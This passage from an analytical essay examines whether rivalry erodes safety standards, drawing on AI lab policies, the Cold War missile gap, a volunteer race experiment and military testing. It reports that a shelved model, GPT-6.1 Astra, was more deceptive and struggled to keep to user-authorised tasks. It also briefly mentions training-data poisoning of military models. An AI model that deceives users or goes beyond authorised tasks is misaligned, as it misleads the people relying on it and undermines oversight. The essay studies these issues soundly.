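The reasoning is that strong safeguards achieve less if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. How much less depends on whether the same attackers would succeed with both models. In an invented example, the rival's model creates a 10% chance of a disaster and OpenAI's creates a 1% chance. If the risks are independent, the total chance is 10.9%. Relaxing OpenAI's safeguards until its own risk is 5% would raise the total to 14.5%, even though its model would still carry half the rival's risk. If every attacker who could succeed with OpenAI's model could also succeed with the rival's, the total would be 10% in both cases.

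Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this exception, whose main weakness is that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. But the exception is narrower than the usual argument for going first, because a rumour that a rival might soon release something dangerous is not enough to trigger it. A company behaves like a player in a stag hunt if it would keep its safeguards as long as its rivals kept theirs, but might relax them if a rival did not.

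### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy already had an exception for rivals, which at first applied only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to cases where a rival was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

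On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore acted on a forecast about its rivals, whereas OpenAI's clause requires confirmation of what a rival has done.

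Rivalry was only part of the explanation. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and future models might need some security measures that no company could put in place alone.

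Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could force an expensive pause. This is a good argument for changing the policy, and it would hold even if Anthropic had no rivals.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It also undertook to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which are not binding. For "highly capable" models, which could do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, it made two promises to delay if necessary:

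- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

These promises also suggest a stag hunt, because Anthropic would wait if it knew its rivals were being careful. But the standard of proof is high, since doubt about a single competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. If five competitors each independently had a 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all five were careful would be only 59%. Anthropic's policy therefore lets it go ahead in uncertain cases, whereas OpenAI's clause keeps its safeguards in place.

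A company in a prisoner's dilemma might make the same promises, knowing it would rarely have to keep them. The policy's wording therefore can't show how Anthropic would behave if its rivals held back.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, reports that many outsiders said Anthropic had broken its word, and asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a believable signal of danger because of the sacrifice involved, while a report that describes a high risk but defends the release would attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adding the new reports.

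They nonetheless came to see the change more favourably, because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. That defence is reasonable, but it implies that the original commitment had been worth less than many people thought.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

The strongest evidence that companies sometimes hold back is OpenAI's decision to drop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October 2026. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

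OpenAI had competitors with strong models, so delaying carried some commercial risk. But its release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November suggests that the delay was short. Customers who ask an AI model to work on their files or accounts also have good reason to avoid one that deceives them. The episode therefore most resembles the case in the two-player table where waiting is best whatever the rival does, because releasing a faulty product would have harmed OpenAI considerably and a short delay probably gave its rivals little advantage.

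This makes the decision weaker evidence about dangers that customers don't notice. A model that is pleasant to use but helps a few people plan attacks might bring in revenue until something went wrong. OpenAI would have a stronger commercial reason to release such a model and would depend more on its own safety rules.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects its weights from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved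 more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. The delay did not affect models already on sale.

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow a cycle in which each model helps build a better one. He proposed that all companies wait 60 to 90 days.

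Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The 14-day wait may slow progress more, because it applies to every new frontier model.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that such a wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days if it lasted 14 days and by 126 days if it lasted 60. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

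Neither estimate covers the six-week training delay or measures what the extra safety work achieves. Even in six weeks, 100 people would do more than 11 years' worth of one person's safety work. That could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived only slightly later.

Some critics think the measures are far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei's first essay on slowing down, from September, to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the new proposals, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland argues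 an international agreement is probably necessary.

In February, Anthropic said it could not commit to pausing alone, but nine months later it chose to delay alone. These positions are consistent if a six-week delay does the company little harm and a long pause would do it a great deal. In that case, the short delay resembles OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, because Anthropic could wait without much harm whatever its rivals did.

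A longer slowdown looks more like a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. In a stag hunt, reliable information about one another might be enough for the companies to slow down together, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need penalties for cheating. Amodei has asked for outside inspection and laws that block dangerous models, which would help in either case.

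So far there is little sign that Anthropic's delay has led a rival to delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, but a company gives up much less by supporting future rules than by postponing its own model. When Anthropic made earlier, temporary changes of pace, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". In the model of Choi and co-authors, a firm in a race driven by fear of missing out will wait only if it expects its rival to wait too. A rule that outsiders can check gives the firm a better reason to expect that than a delay that a chief executive can end at any time.

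## Whether fear of a rival lowers safety standards

An organisation that deploys a less reliable system because a rival is close hasn't necessarily lowered its standards. The invented system gains 10 if it works and loses 40 if it fails. If only a working system stops the rival, the highest failure rate the organisation should accept is 3% with no rival and 31% when the expected loss from the rival is 20. It applies the same rule either way and accepts more errors with a rival because waiting is then worse. Once the threat from the rival ends, the limit should return to 3%.

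A lasting decline in safety standards needs a further cause. The organisation may overestimate its rival. If it puts the expected loss at 20 when it is really 5, it will accept a failure rate of up to 31% instead of about 12%. It may ignore harm to outsiders and so underestimate the harm failures do. It may also keep the emergency limit after the emergency ends. With no rival left, deploying a system that fails 31% of the time is worth −5.5, while more testing is worth 8.5. And if each side treats the other's haste as a reason to hurry, both limits can keep rising even if the original threat doesn't change.

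### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and weeks later the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans mistakenly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Belief in this "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 presidential election and helped set lasting patterns in the nuclear arms race, according to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021).

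American intelligence agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. A memorandum of 6 September 1961, published by the State Department, gives views ranging from "a few" launchers to 125 and adds that the official estimate of 50 to 100 was "probably too high". Two weeks later, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the figure sharply. The Air Force dissented and held to a much higher number, according to another printing of that estimate, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). A later estimate published by the State Department records that by 1963 analysts had concluded that the first generation of Soviet ICBMs never had more than four launchers, all at one site.

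| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Official estimate until September 1961 | 50–100 |
| Revised estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 |
| Finding in 1963 | 4 |

The original estimate was 12 to 25 times too high, and even the revised one was at least twice the true number. The Air Force also expected 250 launchers by mid-1963, but the 1963 estimate was only 105 to 120 in operation that October. The Air Force stood to gain from a high estimate because it would have operated many of the missiles that the United States built in response.

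Missing information only partly explains why the United States overestimated the Soviet missile force. A CIA history (1975) attributes the error to an "information gap of major proportions", which photographs and other intelligence closed in late 1961. But in April 1960 a group of American intelligence officers had concluded that the Soviet Union had just one operational ICBM site, and official estimates remained far too high for another 17 months. The United States had also made a similar mistake a few years earlier, over a "bomber gap" that reconnaissance flights disproved.

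Caution can lead to overestimating a rival's threat. An analyst who fears missing a threat may report the top of the plausible range. If a leader then treats that number as the most likely one and adds a further margin for safety, they have both allowed for the same risk. To avoid this, analysts could report their best estimate and the range around it, and let the leader decide how much caution the stakes require.

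The missile gap shows how badly a government can misjudge its rival, but it doesn't show that the government accepted less reliable missiles as a result. Leaders can also overestimate how much a lead is worth. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI competition between the United States and China has no finish line, and that leads are short-lived because knowledge spreads quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way.

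Suppose the organisation in the worked example loses 1 unit for each month it is behind, and the rival is sure to go first. If the rival's lead lasts four months, the organisation loses only 4, which is too little to justify deploying a system with a 15% failure rate. If the lead lasts two years, it loses 24, which is more than enough. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips have lasted for decades. A military lead that depends on factories and trained troops may therefore last much longer than a lead in AI models, and even a short military lead would matter if a war began while it lasted.

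### Nuclear risk limits and the AI arms race

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes the most detailed case that fear of a rival has weakened AI safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that companies and some AI safety groups have used talk of an arms race with China to replace established limits on risk with vaguer, weaker ones.

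Their argument starts from the difference between risk tolerance, which is how much risk a society is willing to bear, and a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. Setting the tolerance is a political decision. Once there is a threshold, engineers can test whether a system's risk exceeds it.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the American atomic bomb and later on civilian nuclear power, helped develop this approach. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the accepted risks of everyday life. The design target was far lower, but Khlaaf and Myers West give two inconsistent figures for it. One is 10⁻⁸ per person per year, or one death every 100 years among a million people. The other is 0.1 deaths a year per million people, or one every 10 years.

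Starr believed that experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable. Starr also noted that people may think it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, although an expected-value calculation that adds up the days treats the two as equal. Starr thought that autocratic governments and military organisations rely too heavily on such totals, while democracies also consider how much harm falls on each person. This concern also applies to the alarm rule, which can justify placing a very large risk on a few people if the total benefit is big enough.

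The United States developed these methods during its nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, and Starr had supported the atomic bombing of Japan. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that a country can compete with a dangerous rival while keeping strict limits on risk.

A weakness of this comparison is that Starr's limits were for civilian power stations, and the Soviet Union could not have defeated the United States by building its own first. During the same arms race, the US Air Force flew bombers with nuclear weapons aboard and accepted that some would crash. The history therefore shows that strict civilian standards can survive an arms race, but it gives much less reason to expect that standards for weapons will. However, the paper also cites a Pentagon safety standard that limits acceptable risk for military systems.

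Engineers often express such limits as Safety Integrity Levels, which specify how often a protective system may fail when needed. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets level 1 takes 29 consecutive trials without a failure, and level 4 takes almost 30,000.

| Safety Integrity Level | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10% |
| 2 | 0.1–1% |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001–0.01% |

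AI companies' safety rules rarely contain numbers like these. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has defined a catastrophe or said how unlikely it must be. They also object to a new use of the term "safety case". A safety case is traditionally an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses a safety case to help set the target, and a company that writes both the target and the argument for having met it is unlikely to fail.

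They similarly argue that a model's score on a general test, such as a set of puzzles, is poor evidence that it can safely help choose targets. They compare this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design under particular rules because no test could show that vehicles in general are safe.

These are good criticisms of how companies measure risk, but they don't show that fear of China caused the problem. The paper acknowledges that no government or international body had agreed on a risk threshold for AI, so companies were often setting a first standard instead of lowering an existing one. They also had commercial reasons to prefer flexible rules, and a model with thousands of uses is hard to test for all of them. The evidence that rivalry matters is mostly statements by officials and executives, plus the Pentagon's creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation"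 after a task force on evaluating language models. The paper doesn't compare failure rates before and after the arms-race argument became common. GAO's later finding that the Pentagon had cut its test office fits the argument better, though many of the department's other safeguards were already unfinished before the order to hurry.

Returning to the old standards might not be enough. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) find that the military's usual checks of a technology's readiness miss important features of AI. They propose stricter checks of reliability, transparency and how well people can work with the system. Browne and Bailey work for the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, so pressure for higher standards also comes from inside the armed forces.

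Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety threshold for AI because AI fails in unfamiliar and unpredictable ways. That is a reason not to rely on a single average, but an army choosing between software and tired analysts still has to compare them. If it holds the software to a much stricter standard than the analysts, it may keep using the analysts even if they do more harm.

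### How weak testing can help the enemy

Even a government that cared only about winning would have reason to worry about weak testing. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that commercial models share data and suppliers with the military systems built on them. An enemy might plant false information on websites used to train a model, or study the public version to find ways to make the military one fail. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) likewise argues that giving up safeguards to win an AI race brings neither a lasting lead nor greater security.

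An ordinary failure rate would not reveal the danger that an enemy has found a way to make the system fail whenever it is used. In the worked example, deploying a system that fails 5% of the time has a value of 7.5. A 25% chance that the enemy has found such a method would raise the overall failure rate to about 29% and lower the value to about −4.4. The actual chance of such an attack is unknown. Researchers have shown that some attacks on commercial models are possible, but the paper gives no case of an army losing a battle because of one.

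### A race between paid volunteers

Experiments can test how people respond to a rival more directly than official documents can. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired volunteers online to play rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and every later round.

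The player who went furthest won a prize worth £2. A winner who had played unsafely risked losing all the money they had earned in the race. This private risk equalled the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Volunteers received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more.

The researchers' two main preregistered hypotheses were that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general willingness to gamble would predict unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. Among the 338 participants analysed, both groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time after the first round. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which did so 64% of the time.

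The rules may explain why the higher maximum made so little difference. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, one unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe. Even in the 90% group, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback. A player who makes it earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout and splitting the prize.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, which is less reliable than testing a prediction made in advance. The best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the rival in the previous round. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played unsafely, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. In the type of model the researchers had registered, the link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

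The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed models. Players who had just played unsafely were, if anything, slightly more likely to do so again when they were ahead.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. Governments also may not behave as these volunteers did. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a military accident can kill people on both sides. Governments have testers, spies and months to think, and much more than £2 at stake. Those differences could make them more careful than the volunteers, but could also put them under greater pressure.

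The result is more useful as a guide to what to look for in real rivalries. If governments behave like the volunteers, we would expect them to cut testing soon after a rival deploys a system, even when their own estimate of the danger has not changed. Records of when armies changed their testing rules could show whether this happens.

AI models have also played games of this kind. *GT-HarmBench* gave 15 models 1,535 written scenarios, many of them about rivalries between states or companies. The models chose the option that was best for everyone 61% of the time overall but only 47% in prisoner's dilemmas, where the rate ranged from 2% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. When given only the payoffs, without the story, the models chose the selfish option in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.

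Companies have since released newer models, so the rankings are out of date. The effect of wording still matters, because an official who asks a model for advice could get a different answer depending on whether the question describes the people at risk or only the payoffs.

### Why armed forces want reliable weapons

Many defence experts doubt that fear of a rival would lead an army to accept weapons that don't work. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who once oversaw the Pentagon office responsible for autonomous weapons policy, said in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries". An unreliable weapon can waste an attack, hit friendly troops, get commanders killed or lose a battle.

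*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) says that armed forces are often cautious about new technology and that the difficulty of testing AI has slowed the American military's adoption of it. People tend to expect too much of a technology at first. After some failures they may trust it too little, even once it has improved. An army that trusts AI too little would be too slow to deploy it, and more pressure from a rival could bring it closer to the right decision.

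During the years of the missile gap, the US Air Force was developing satellites to detect Soviet missile launches and badly wanted them to work. Three of the 12 satellite launches failed, and the other satellites gave only crude warning. Worries about cost and reliability kept the system in research and development, and the United States did not depend on it despite fearing a Soviet attack.

Delaying deployment can also kill people. Horowitz points out that tired, angry or poorly trained people make deadly mistakes, and that software might make fewer. Suppose that an army's existing weapons kill 20 bystanders a month, and a new AI-guided weapon would kill 12. Two more years of testing would reduce that to 8, but 192 more bystanders would die during those two years than if the army deployed the new weapon immediately. Even if early deployment prevented any later improvement, the better weapon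 would have to be used for another four years to make up for those deaths.

That calculation assumes that the army carries out the same number of attacks with either weapon. If the new one is so quick and cheap that the army attacks twice as often, it will kill 24 bystanders a month, more than the old one. Recent American and Israeli campaigns suggest this is a serious possibility, because software for finding targets made it easier to attack many more of them.

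An army also cares more about reliability when a failure means that a weapon misses its target or kills the army's own troops, and much less when the victims are foreign civilians. Even a risk to its own side may not make it careful, as the neglect of Patriot's identification equipment showed. Commanders learn most quickly from frequent, visible failures, like those of small drones in Ukraine, and far less from a missile defence that has never faced an attack.

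Horowitz worries more about senior leaders than about troops. Troops have training and procedures to stop them from trusting a machine too much, and they face consequences if they misuse it. Leaders who rely on AI for advice may have none of these safeguards, and they may also be the people who order everyone else to hurry.

States that doubt their nuclear weapons would survive a first strike are another exception. Horowitz expects them to take more dangerous risks with AI because they fear losing the ability to retaliate. This follows from the logic of the tolerated failure rate, and it means caution is likely to be weakest in the countries that feel most threatened. There is still very little evidence about how states will use AI with nuclear weapons, so this is only a prediction.

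In CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that military competition over it does not meet the usual definition of an arms race. But Scharre warns that countries that believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

### Standards that recovered and one that did not

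Safety standards lowered under pressure can recover. Strategic Air Command's practice of keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air had led to crashes, and it ended the practice once better warning gave crews time to take off. NORAD got a separate test centre after its false alarm of November 1979, but this is a less direct example because the unsafe testing had resulted from a shortage of money, not a decision to hurry.

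Missile defence is the clearest case of an exception that continued after its deadline had passed. The Pentagon waived its usual testing rule to deploy the system by 2004, yet 20 years later the plan for a replacement interceptor still overlapped design with production. North Korea remained a threat, but an urgent deadline set in 2002 can't explain why the programme was taking the same risk in 2024.

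The bomber crashes were impossible to overlook, and Strategic Air Command had found another way to protect its aircraft. The weaknesses of missile defence were easier to tolerate because no enemy had attacked, and the programme had no deadline for returning to the normal rule. Three cases are too few to show how often standards recover, and Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause is too recent to count as evidence either way.
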